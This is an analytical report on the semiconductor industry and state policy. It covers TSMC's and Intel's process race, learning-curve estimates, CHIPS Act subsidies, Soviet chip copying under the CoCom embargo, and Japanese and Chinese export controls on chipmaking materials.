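| 14 nm, 2014 | 10 nm, 2017 (by Intel's own count) | Intel, by 3 years |
| 10 nm, 2019 | 7 nm, 2018 | TSMC, by 1 year |
| Intel 4, 2023 | 5 nm, 2020 | TSMC, by 3 years |
| 18A, late 2025 | 2 nm, late 2025 (same type of transistor) | Level in date, but TSMC's is denser |

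Intel's three-year lead turned into a deficit within a single generation, most directly because its 10 nm process failed. Intel still had very large sales of computer and server chips in 2016, so a shortage of production experience cannot explain that failure. Intel's absence from the phone market matters more for what followed. TSMC had customers who wanted a better process almost every year, and their orders paid for the development and gave its engineers wafers to learn from. Volume alone was not enough, since Samsung also made phone chips in huge numbers and is still far behind TSMC as a foundry.

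### How experience carries over

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM chips rarely lowered costs in the next. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) suggests that logic chips are different. It uses 17,089 survey responses from fabless companies, which reported the price, quantity, features and country of manufacture of the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of all wafers made for such companies.

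Goldberg and colleagues inferred production costs from these prices. Their model allows for quality, wages and competition, and for the possibility that a foundry sells cheaply at first in order to gain experience. The main results come to roughly:

- experience = own past output on this process + 0.18 × own past output on other processes + 0.14 × other countries' past output on this process
- cost = constant × experience^(−0.36)

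Costs therefore fall by about 22% with each doubling of experience, close to the figure for DRAM. The important difference from DRAM is the term for other processes. Suppose two foundries have each made 100,000 wafers on a new process, but one has also made a million on other processes. In thousands of wafers, the established foundry's experience is 100 + 0.18 × 1,000 + 0.14 × 100 = 294, while the newcomer's is 100 + 0.14 × 100 = 114. The established foundry's costs are then about 29% lower, so its lead can outlast a single generation.

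Followers also have an advantage, because they can learn from production abroad. A foundry learns only a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own, but the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the knowledge spreads through licences, the hiring of engineers, customers who order from several foundries, and toolmakers such as ASML.

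The size of the learning effect depends heavily on how the model treats knowledge from elsewhere. If a foundry learns only from its own output on the same process, the estimate is 4.5% per doubling. It rises to 12.4% when the model includes learning from other processes, and reaches 22% only when it includes learning from abroad. The evidence for foreign learning is that countries entering late, such as China, charged low prices from the start. Temporary subsidies for new production could also explain those prices, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule them out. The data give only each foundry's country, so the model treats TSMC and UMC as a single company. It also leaves out the chips Intel made for itself.

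Learning alone does not justify a subsidy, because a company that keeps all the benefits of its experience already has reason to produce at a loss early on. The study estimates that Taiwan's foundries did so, giving up a median of 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to gain experience, more than foundries in any other country. The case for a subsidy is stronger when knowledge spreads to other companies, but, as with DRAM, some of the benefit goes abroad. The knowledge spreads partly because companies choose to share it, so a government can try to keep it from a rival. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

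They also conclude that China's subsidies are not exceptional for the size of its economy. For 2010–22 they count $42 of support per $1,000 of average annual GDP in China and $51 in South Korea. This comparison is weak because almost all of South Korea's figure comes from one $72 billion package announced in 2021, which is a promise rather than spending.

### Did the state create TSMC's lead?

There is a strong case that Taiwan would have had no TSMC without its government. South Korea had conglomerates that could absorb years of losses, but Taiwan's companies were mostly small, so the state had to take the early risks. It paid for the RCA licence, the first factory and the training, and was TSMC's largest shareholder when experienced foreign chipmakers would not invest.

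The same government had less success elsewhere with similar methods. It made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the National Academies found only modest results for a large investment. ITRI created a DRAM maker, Vanguard, which gave up on memory in the early 2000s. UMC stopped trying to keep up with the most advanced processes in 2018. A closer comparison is Singapore's state-backed foundry, Chartered Semiconductor, which opened in the same year as TSMC but never caught up with it. Singapore sold it in 2009.

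The timing also limits how much state support can explain. That support was greatest before 1990, and TSMC passed Intel almost thirty years later. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2019 Taiwan subsidised production less than any of the six other countries and regions they analysed. They treat cost differences that the rest of their model doesn't explain as subsidies, so the estimate could also reflect something particular to TSMC. A 2019 OECD study, however, lists Taiwan among the industry's major supporters, partly because it counted research grants and tax breaks.

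Taiwan's government deserves much of the credit for Taiwan's entry into the chip industry. But TSMC's choice to serve only outside customers, its contract with Apple and Intel's mistakes better explain how Taiwan took the lead.

### Money promised and wafers produced

Other governments have tried to reduce their dependence on Taiwan by paying for factories at home. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) puts the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 at $52.7 billion and the European Union's Chips Act at over €43 billion. The American sum includes $39 billion for manufacturing. A separate American tax credit originally covered 25% of the cost of a factory, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. For comparison, TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

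The US Department of Commerce paid its grants in stages, as companies reached agreed milestones. An award therefore did not mean that a company had been paid, much less that it was producing chips.

| Project | Public money | Original start date | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion in grants, up to $5 billion in loans | 2024 | 4 nm chips since late 2024 |
| Intel, Arizona | Part of a $7.9 billion award | 2024 | 18A chips since late 2025 |
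| Intel, Ohio | Part of the same award | 2025 | None; Intel has moved the start to 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung, Texas | $4.7 billion in grants | 2024 | Delayed to 2026 or later |
| Rapidus, Japan | About $15 billion for research | 2027 | Pilot line only |

Intel had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS award by August 2025, when the US government changed the terms and took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of this was not new money, because $5.7 billion came from the rest of that award and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel got cash sooner and no longer had to meet the award's milestones, so the government lost a way to press Intel to build new factories. The government also gained the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

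The investment could not provide Intel's factories with outside customers. In July 2025 Intel had warned that it might abandon 14A, the process after 18A, unless it found a large outside customer. It signed its first outside customer for the 18A family in November 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. The customer, which Intel has not named, will use an improved version called 18A-P. That version has been in risk production (trial runs before full production) since June, Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Intel has not disclosed the order's size or when volume production will begin.

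Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also said that 18A's yield had reached 70%, but he did not give the die size. By the simple yield formula, a process that yields 70% on a 100 mm² die would yield 6% on an 800 mm² one (0.7 to the 8th power). The figure is therefore encouraging for laptop processors but is weak evidence of how well 18A would work for large AI chips. Intel may find customers sooner in packaging, where TSMC has been short of capacity. Rojas reports that Microsoft will use Intel's EMIB technology, which connects dies through small silicon bridges, for some of its own chips.

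TSMC has had more success in the United States than Intel has had with outside customers. Its Arizona plans have grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in July 2026, when it added $100 billion for at least four more factories. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, would not give a schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. Arizona's output is still small compared with TSMC's total. TSMC designed its first factory there to make 240,000 wafers a year, while the whole company can make about 17 million, counting older processes. TSMC is also building 13 advanced chip and packaging factories in Taiwan.

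Production costs more in Arizona than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company 5% to 20% more. TSMC expects its new foreign factories to lower the whole company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. The implied cost difference depends on the foreign factories' share of sales. If the margin in Taiwan were 70% and foreign factories made 10% of sales, a 3-point reduction would imply a margin of 40% abroad, and so twice the cost per dollar of sales. If they made 20% of sales, it would imply a margin of 55% and 1.5 times the cost. The difference should shrink as the factories use more of their capacity.

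TSMC can afford this. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. Its 2 nm process rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts total third-quarter revenue at $46.7 billion, so the new process brought in roughly $3 billion that quarter.

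Japan has a TSMC factory, but it is also taking the harder route of paying for a new company, Rapidus, to go straight to 2 nm chips with technology from IBM. Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, and most of its money comes from the state. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of $15 billion in government support for research. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025. By July 2026 it had EUV machines running and a prototype transistor but no customer committed to volume orders, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

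Once a chipmaker has working transistors, it must still produce working SRAM, a fast memory in processors that usually needs six closely matched transistors for each bit. Chipmakers use large blocks of SRAM to test a new process. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes the company's difficulty in getting from transistors to memory cells. Rapidus needed working SRAM by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule. TSMC, by contrast, reported in July that test chips for A14, the generation after 2 nm, had an SRAM yield of almost 90%.

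Rapidus said in November that it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). In December it narrowed the plan for that period to standard chips for uses such as cars and robots, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. AI data-centre chips, which most of its potential customers want, will follow in the year starting April 2028 or later. TSMC plans to have A14 in volume production in 2028.

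## The Soviet Union: copying chips under a Western embargo

The Soviet Union had far less access to foreign licences, tools and customers than South Korea and Taiwan had when they entered the chip industry. It had a large research budget and a military that wanted chips, but Western governments restricted what their companies could sell it. In the 1980s most American estimates put its chips and computers roughly three to ten years behind, and by 1990 there was no sign that it was catching up.

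### What CoCom denied

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, describes it as an informal body with no treaty behind it. Its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland. CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear energy and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list covered advanced chips, computers and chipmaking machines. The United States restricted further products on its own and claimed authority over American goods that other countries re-exported.

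The embargo was never complete. During the détente of the 1970s, the allies approved the sale of semiconductor factories to the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it some highly advanced computers and machine tools. The Soviet Union also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before CoCom restricted that material around 1980. Each member interpreted CoCom's lists for itself, so one government might approve a sale that another would have refused, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*.

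### The decision to copy

Soviet leaders at first planned their own research base. In 1962 they chose a new town near Moscow, soon named Zelenograd, as the national centre for microelectronics, with research institutes and pilot factories side by side. Soviet institutes also designed their own computers.

In 1967 the Soviet government announced a single family of mainframe computers called Ryad. Five East European countries joined the project in 1969, and the CIA believed that the final decision to follow IBM's System/360 came that year. One reason, according to an engineer's recollection published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, was that the new computers had to exchange data with IBM's, which already dominated. This required handling data in eight-bit units, as System/360 did, while Soviet machines used other sizes. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), since declassified,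 adds that copying a proven system avoided much of the development cost and most of the software cost.

Chip designers made a similar choice. The CIA identified 20 Soviet microprocessors and thought that most were modeled on American products. The designers adapted the circuits to what Soviet factories could make, and they split many processors across several simpler chips because a single-chip processor required better equipment and tighter process control. An American company that examined one Soviet microprocessor in 1978 found signs of original design, so a lack of design talent does not explain the copying.

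### Buying tools in secret

In September 1985 the US government published a paper on how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, sent out copies with a covering note, now declassified as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985). In one of the two programmes the paper describes, a commission of defence ministries asked spies and trade officials for single samples and documents that engineers could study. The commission set aside 4.5 million rubles to obtain an American memory-chip tester. The Soviet Union got the tester and copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work.

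The other programme bought machinery in bulk for production lines. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers (which grow the silicon for wafers), 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners. Over about a decade, it obtained several thousand major pieces of chipmaking equipment. Much of this went through middlemen such as Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he tried to deliver seven American VAX computers, which Soviet engineers could have used to design chips, but Swedish and West German authorities seized most of the shipment.

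The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for illegal goods and filled only about a third of their requests each year. About 70% of what they obtained was under export control, both in 1976–80 and in 1981–85, when controls were tighter. The assessment concludes that the embargo raised costs but rarely stopped a determined effort. Some of these figures come from documents that a KGB officer passed to French intelligence in 1981, and the Soviet officials who wrote them had reason to exaggerate their successes.

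The embargo was also expensive for the countries that imposed it. The 1987 study estimated that controls cost American companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. A Defense Department study had estimated that the controls saved the United States and its allies roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year in military spending. The two figures are hard to compare, because lost sales are not lost profits and the savings figure is based on only 79 export applications. The National Academies found the department's method unconvincing, and the department rejected the Academies' study.

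### How far behind

The table collects American estimates of the Soviet lag. The earliest public figure for chips comes from the 1985 paper on Soviet acquisitions. The others come from a 1983 intelligence estimate (released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*), the CIA's 1985 assessment, and two National Academies reports, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) and *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

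| Date | Field | Lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 | 1985 acquisitions paper |
| 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5; up to 15 in some computing | CIA |
| Late 1984 | Memory chips | 3–5 | CIA |
| Late 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 | CIA |
| Late 1984 | Mainframe computers | 7–8 | CIA |
| Late 1984 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 | CIA |
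| 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 | 1985 acquisitions paper |
| 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 | National Academies |
| 1990 | Most key technologies | At least 5–10 | National Academies |

The CIA's figures for late 1984 use the milestone measure, which is the time between a customer first receiving an American product and a Soviet customer first receiving an equivalent one. This measure understates the Soviet lag because it counts a handful of poor machines as much as mass production. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the lag in mainframes, for a total of 11 to 12 years.

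The only sign that the Soviet Union was catching up rapidly is the fall in the microelectronics gap from 10–12 years to 4–6. The acquisitions paper attributed this to Western equipment, but it was also arguing for stricter controls. It predicted that the gap would widen again as chips became harder to copy. The CIA likewise forecast that the American lead would grow by one to three years by 1986. The broader estimates of 1987 and 1990 cover different technologies, so they cannot show whether the gap in chips widened, but neither shows any general narrowing.

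### Why copying did not close the gap

A country that copies technology necessarily starts late. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how an American microprocessor was built. A factory then had to learn to make it, while American companies were designing the next one. When the first Ryad computers reached customers, IBM was already delivering System/370, the successor to the machines that Ryad copied.

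Engineers can also learn a chip's circuit from the finished product, but little about how it was manufactured. The National Academies point out that American companies needed considerable time to duplicate a product at their own foreign subsidiaries, even with all the equipment and process details. The Academies therefore consider copying dense chips generally unproductive. They suggest that relying on outdated Western technology may have widened the Soviet lag, although nobody can know how well the Soviet Union would have done with its own designs.

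Materials were another weakness. In the 1970s a Japanese company built a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment. This is the clearest evidence that access to tools was not enough, though it concerns only one factory. The product was also nearly obsolete. The Japanese company stopped making it in 1976, the year it handed over the factory.

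Other comparisons suggest the embargo was only part of the problem. Bulgaria, which was under the same embargo and also had a planned economy, began making a 200-megabyte disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced one. The CIA put the Soviet lag in software at five to ten years, even though a stolen program is far easier to reproduce than a chip. Weak hardware explains some of that lag, but the CIA also blamed low pay for programmers, poor contact with users, and secrecy that led institutes to duplicate each other's programs.

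Secrecy and planning caused similar trouble in hardware. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, so stopping a line to introduce a new product was a risk with little reward. Design institutes were separate from factories and sometimes produced designs that the factories could not make. The CIA's list of causes includes all of this, along with officials' fear that widespread computers would weaken their control of information, but it does not include the embargo. However, the same assessment says that a complete Western factory could close a particular gap for a while, and the allies' restrictions made such factories harder to get.

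The Soviet Union also had no large consumer market to give its factories practice. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Irwin and Klenow's learning formula for memory chips shows roughly how this could affect costs, if one year's output stands in for experience. The formula counts a producer's own output in full and other producers' output at 0.3. A Western company that made 10 million of the 60 million chips would have 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 million chips' worth of experience. A Soviet producer that made 0.6 million chips and learned nothing from abroad would have only 0.6 million, and its costs would be 3.3 times as high. If it learned from foreign production as freely as Western companies did, it would have 0.6 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.6 million, and its costs would be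 only about 10% higher than the Western company's.

Isolation could therefore make a small market much more damaging. The Soviet Union was isolated both by CoCom, which restricted tools and contacts, and by its own government, which restricted travel, trade and the flow of information. Soviet chips also had pins 2.5 mm apart instead of the usual 2.54 mm, which made the chips hard to sell in the West. Because the embargo and the planned economy both lasted through the whole period, we cannot tell from the record how many years of the lag each caused. The Soviet Union would probably have trailed even without CoCom, given the Yerevan factory, the software lag and the Bulgarian disk drive. If the estimate is right, the lag narrowed after the Soviet Union bought Western equipment, which suggests that a tighter embargo would have left it further behind.

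The Soviet military got more out of the same system because it had first claim on the best scientists, materials and foreign equipment. The National Academies judged many Soviet weapons in service to be as modern as Western ones. But a military needs far fewer chips than a whole economy, and weapons designers could work around weak chips. Soviet long-range missiles, for example, carried three computers so that one could fail without ruining the flight.

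### Has imitation become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers have largely lost their advantage in developing advanced weapons. Political scientists have often assumed that latecomers benefit because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but modern China has struggled to build fighter jets that match American ones, despite spying and far better communications.

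Their explanation starts with complexity. A modern weapon has many more parts than an old one, and they have to work together within very narrow limits. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. For example, 10 parts form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form almost 500,000. Small faults are therefore common and hard to trace. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a fighter jet with millions of lines of code would have 5,900 defects in each million.

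Engineers learn to solve such problems through long trial and error. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can use it but have not written it down and perhaps could not. It is also spread across many teams and suppliers, so no single person or document has all of it. An imitator with stolen plans for a jet engine still has to repeat much of the testing, and the same reasoning applies to chipmaking.

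The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts this argument for the most advanced weapons but objects that much military technology spreads in other ways. A country may not need to match the best system if it can build a simpler one in large numbers. This objection is stronger for computing than for fighter jets, because a data centre can replace a faulty chip and use more chips to make up for slow ones, while an engine failure can destroy a single-engine aircraft.

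A more serious objection is that Samsung and TSMC caught up with the leaders while chips were becoming more complex with every generation. Both had a great deal of foreign help, so Gilli and Gilli could reply that the leaders were willing to teach them. If so, complexity mainly increases the disadvantage of being cut off from people who already know how to do the work, and an imitator's chances depend on how cut off it is.

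### How China's position differs

China is much less isolated than the Soviet Union was, and its industry is organised differently.

| | Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | China, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Mainly the military and state enterprises; few consumer electronics | Huge sales of phones, computers and cars at home and abroad |
| Trade | Little foreign currency; relied on middlemen for restricted goods | World's largest exporter of goods; can still buy many foreign chips and tools legally |
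| Engineers | Few could study or work abroad | Many have worked for foreign chip companies |
| Companies | Ministries with production quotas | Competing companies, some private, such as Huawei, and many with state investors |

These differences relate to the causes best supported by the Soviet evidence. Chinese chipmakers have enough orders to learn from production, and customers who can reject a bad product. No Soviet chipmaker came close to CXMT's share of the world DRAM market. China's military still relies heavily on foreign inventions, according to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), but it can also draw on a strong commercial industry.

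China has a harder task than the Soviet Union did in one respect. Soviet buyers could get mask aligners and furnaces through front companies because several countries made them and many factories used them. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sells them to a few known customers and has to keep servicing them, so a diverted machine would be hard to hide and keep running. United States controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China can therefore rely on a chokepoint that CoCom never had.

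## When a supplier cuts off its customers: Japan's controls of 2019 and China's mineral controls

Besides EUV machines, chip factories depend on chemicals and metals that only a handful of companies refine, often in a single country. Japan and China have both restricted exports of such materials during political disputes, Japan from 2019 to 2023 and China since 2023. Customers began looking for other suppliers almost at once. They found them within months for one chemical but still depend on the original supplier for another.

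### Japan's controls on three chemicals

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour for them during the Second World War. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced that exporters would need a separate licence for every shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japan's official reason was that South Korea did too little to stop the resale of sensitive goods. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) cites news reports that the move was mostly retaliation for the court's ruling.

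Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to clean and etch wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose. Fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic, goes mainly into flexible screens, so it matters less for chips.

South Korea had far more to lose than Japan. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, calculated that each month South Korea bought $33.6 million of these chemicals from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts, about 250 times as much. Chipmakers could therefore afford almost any substitute, but finding one before stocks ran out was harder. At ten times the price, the chemicals would have cost an extra $302 million a month, less than 4% of those exports.

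### Stockpiling and switching

Kim's *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024) uses South Korean customs data to track the three chemicals. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan between January 2018 and June 2019. The import shares come from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Material | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 | Japan's share of imports, 2019 | Japan's share, 2022 |
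|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 8 | 12 | 32% | 8% |
| Photoresist | 192 | 99 | 110 | 88% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 85 | 83 | 43% | 33% |

Buyers rushed to stock up on photoresist, then bought less for about six months. They turned away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride immediately.

Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each chemical to South Korea with its exports to other countries and with its exports of related products. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 97% in the third quarter of 2019, which fits the customs data. They find no clear effect on the other two chemicals, but Japan had restricted only some types of each. The restricted photoresist was mainly the kind for EUV, and restricted types made up less than 1% of the weight in their customs category. Some of their other results are harder to believe.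 For example, they suggest that the controls may explain a 99% fall in imports of Dutch chipmaking machines that quarter, but chipmakers order such machines many months ahead, and the memory market was in a slump.

The best evidence on EUV photoresist comes from trade with Belgium. South Korea's photoresist imports from there rose about tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests a switch to the much more expensive EUV type. Samsung got around Japan's licences by buying from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and IMEC, the Belgian research centre. Kim found that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time.

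Kim attributes the different reactions to how much of each chemical came from Japan. Buyers who fear a cutoff can stockpile or switch, and switching is easier when other suppliers already serve the market. By Kim's count, Japan supplied 43% of hydrogen fluoride imports and 94% of photoresist imports before the dispute. In his model, this difference is enough to reproduce the different reactions. Buyers also stockpiled or replaced some Japanese materials that Japan never restricted, apparently because they feared it would.

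However, Japan also licensed the three chemicals differently. Kim assumes that Japan never blocked shipments. According to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*, Japan delayed licences for liquid hydrogen fluoride by demanding documents that it normally requires for countries under a UN arms embargo, and approved the first shipment only in November 2019. It approved some photoresist in August and offered three-year licences for part of that trade in December. Buyers of hydrogen fluoride therefore came much closer to being cut off, and three chemicals are too few to separate the effect of licensing from that of Japan's market share.

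### Why hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace

Crude hydrogen fluoride is simple to make by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid, and China makes the most. The crude product contains traces of arsenic, phosphorus and other elements that can ruin a chip, because even tiny amounts change how silicon conducts. Japanese companies imported much of their crude hydrogen fluoride from China and specialised in purifying it. The best grade, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews, was "12N", meaning twelve nines of purity, or about one part of impurity in a trillion.

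South Korean companies were already importing high-purity hydrogen fluoride, removing impurities it had picked up in transit and diluting it for chipmakers. They could also buy the same Chinese raw material as their Japanese competitors. They still had to master the hardest purification steps and persuade chipmakers to test their product, and the dispute gave chipmakers a reason to test it. By January 2020, six months after the controls began, the South Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride.

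EUV photoresist is a mixture of complex polymers and chemicals that release acid under light, and its maker adjusts the recipe to each customer's process. A chipmaker asks for samples, spends weeks or months having the best ones refined, and may then need several more months to check quality in full production. Even a nominally identical photoresist from another company has to go through these tests. Photoresist keeps for only three to six months, so stockpiles give a chipmaker limited time to test a replacement.

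The market is also small. Makers sell photoresist in batches of 10 to 100 kilograms, and Goodman and colleagues report that DuPont and Merck had already stopped developing EUV versions. They thought such companies would need several years to return. One alternative was Inpria, an American start-up that used tin oxide instead of polymers and had Samsung and SK Hynix as investors. Jang reports in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* that JSR later bought Inpria.

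Technical difficulty may be only part of the explanation. South Korean chipmakers could still get EUV photoresist from Belgium and, before long, from Japan on easier terms, so they had less reason to persist with a domestic version.

### After the controls

In August 2019 the South Korean government named 100 strategic products and planned to invest 7.8 trillion won (roughly $6.5 billion at the time) over seven years in producing them domestically. Four South Korean chemical companies roughly tripled their investment between 2019 and 2020. Four Japanese suppliers doubled their investment in South Korea in 2019, while sales by their parent companies in Japan declined. Makioka and Zhang treat these trends as only suggestive because the sample is too small for statistical analysis. But the trends are consistent with some production moving to South Korea, partly under the original suppliers'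 ownership.

Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, after relations improved, and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japanese sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korean chipmakers had not recovered, and in 2022 were worth $8.3 million, 88% less than in 2018. The South Korean company Dongjin Semichem had only just begun mass-producing the kind of photoresist that Japan had restricted. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports at 65% in 2024, down from 93% in 2018, and three Japanese companies' combined share of the EUV photoresist market at 97%. It gives no source for these figures.

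South Korea's success with hydrogen fluoride was incomplete as well. SemiMedia reports that Japan still dominates the gas form, which the most advanced processes need. South Korean refiners also depend on China for raw material. TrendForce's *Anhydrous Hydrogen Fluoride Supply Tightens, Raising Concerns Across Semiconductor Materials Chain* (2026) reports that the raw material's price rose about 40% between January and May 2026. Disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz had reduced the supply of sulphur, which producers need to make sulphuric acid.

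### China's controls on metals

In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. It added antimony in 2024 and in December of that year banned sales of all three metals to the United States. In April 2025 it required licences for seven of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. In October it announced controls on five more and on processing technology, and extended its rules to foreign products containing even traces of certain rare earths, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes. Officials were to review sales case by case if the materials would help make logic chips at 14 nm or below. The rules on foreign products could also have blocked detours like the one Samsung found through Belgium.

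China suspended the October rules a month later as part of a truce. In return, the United States delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension never covered the licences of April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

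| Chinese control | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

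### Why refining is the chokepoint

Gallium and germanium are usually by-products of processing other materials. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains small amounts of gallium, and germanium occurs in zinc ores and some coal. These ores are not especially scarce, but a refinery that already processes bauxite or zinc has to add equipment to recover the gallium or germanium. Many refineries outside China have not done so because the extra revenue is tiny compared with that from the main product. Chinese alumina refineries added the equipment on a large scale, and China now produces nearly all the world's new gallium.

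With rare earths, the difficulty is separation. An ore contains many of the metals together, and they react so similarly that no single step isolates one. Refiners dissolve the ore and mix the solution with a solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. They then repeat the step many times. If each stage raises the ratio of the wanted metal to its neighbour by a factor of 1.5, the ratio after n stages is:

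ratio = starting ratio × 1.5^n

Separating an equal mixture of two metals to 99.99% purity, a ratio of about 10,000 to 1, takes 23 stages even under ideal conditions. A real plant is less efficient and has to separate many metals in turn, so it may need hundreds of stages. It also produces acidic and often radioactive waste. Global Rift puts China's share of rare earth refining at more than 90%, so a country with its own mine can still depend on China for the finished metal.

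AI chips consist mainly of silicon, so a gallium ban would not directly stop their production. Gallium goes into radio chips and power electronics, as Tom's Hardware notes, including some data-centre power supplies. Advanced chipmakers add a little germanium to some transistors so that current flows more easily, but optical fibre and infrared lenses use more of it.

Rare earths matter more for the machines. Lithography machines and wafer-handling robots use strong permanent magnets in their motors, and dysprosium or terbium helps the magnets stay strong when hot. Toolmakers also coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide to protect them from plasma. China has required export licences for all three metals since April 2025. Unlike photoresist, finished magnets keep for years, so a toolmaker can prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling them.

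### How fast other countries can build refineries

An earlier dispute shows roughly how long it can take to replace a supplier. In 2010 China restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a quarrel over islands. A Japanese state agency and a trading company then put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner, which opened a refinery in Malaysia about two years later. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But Lynas at first separated only the lighter, more common rare earths. It first produced dysprosium, a heavier one, in May 2025, almost 15 years after the cutoff.

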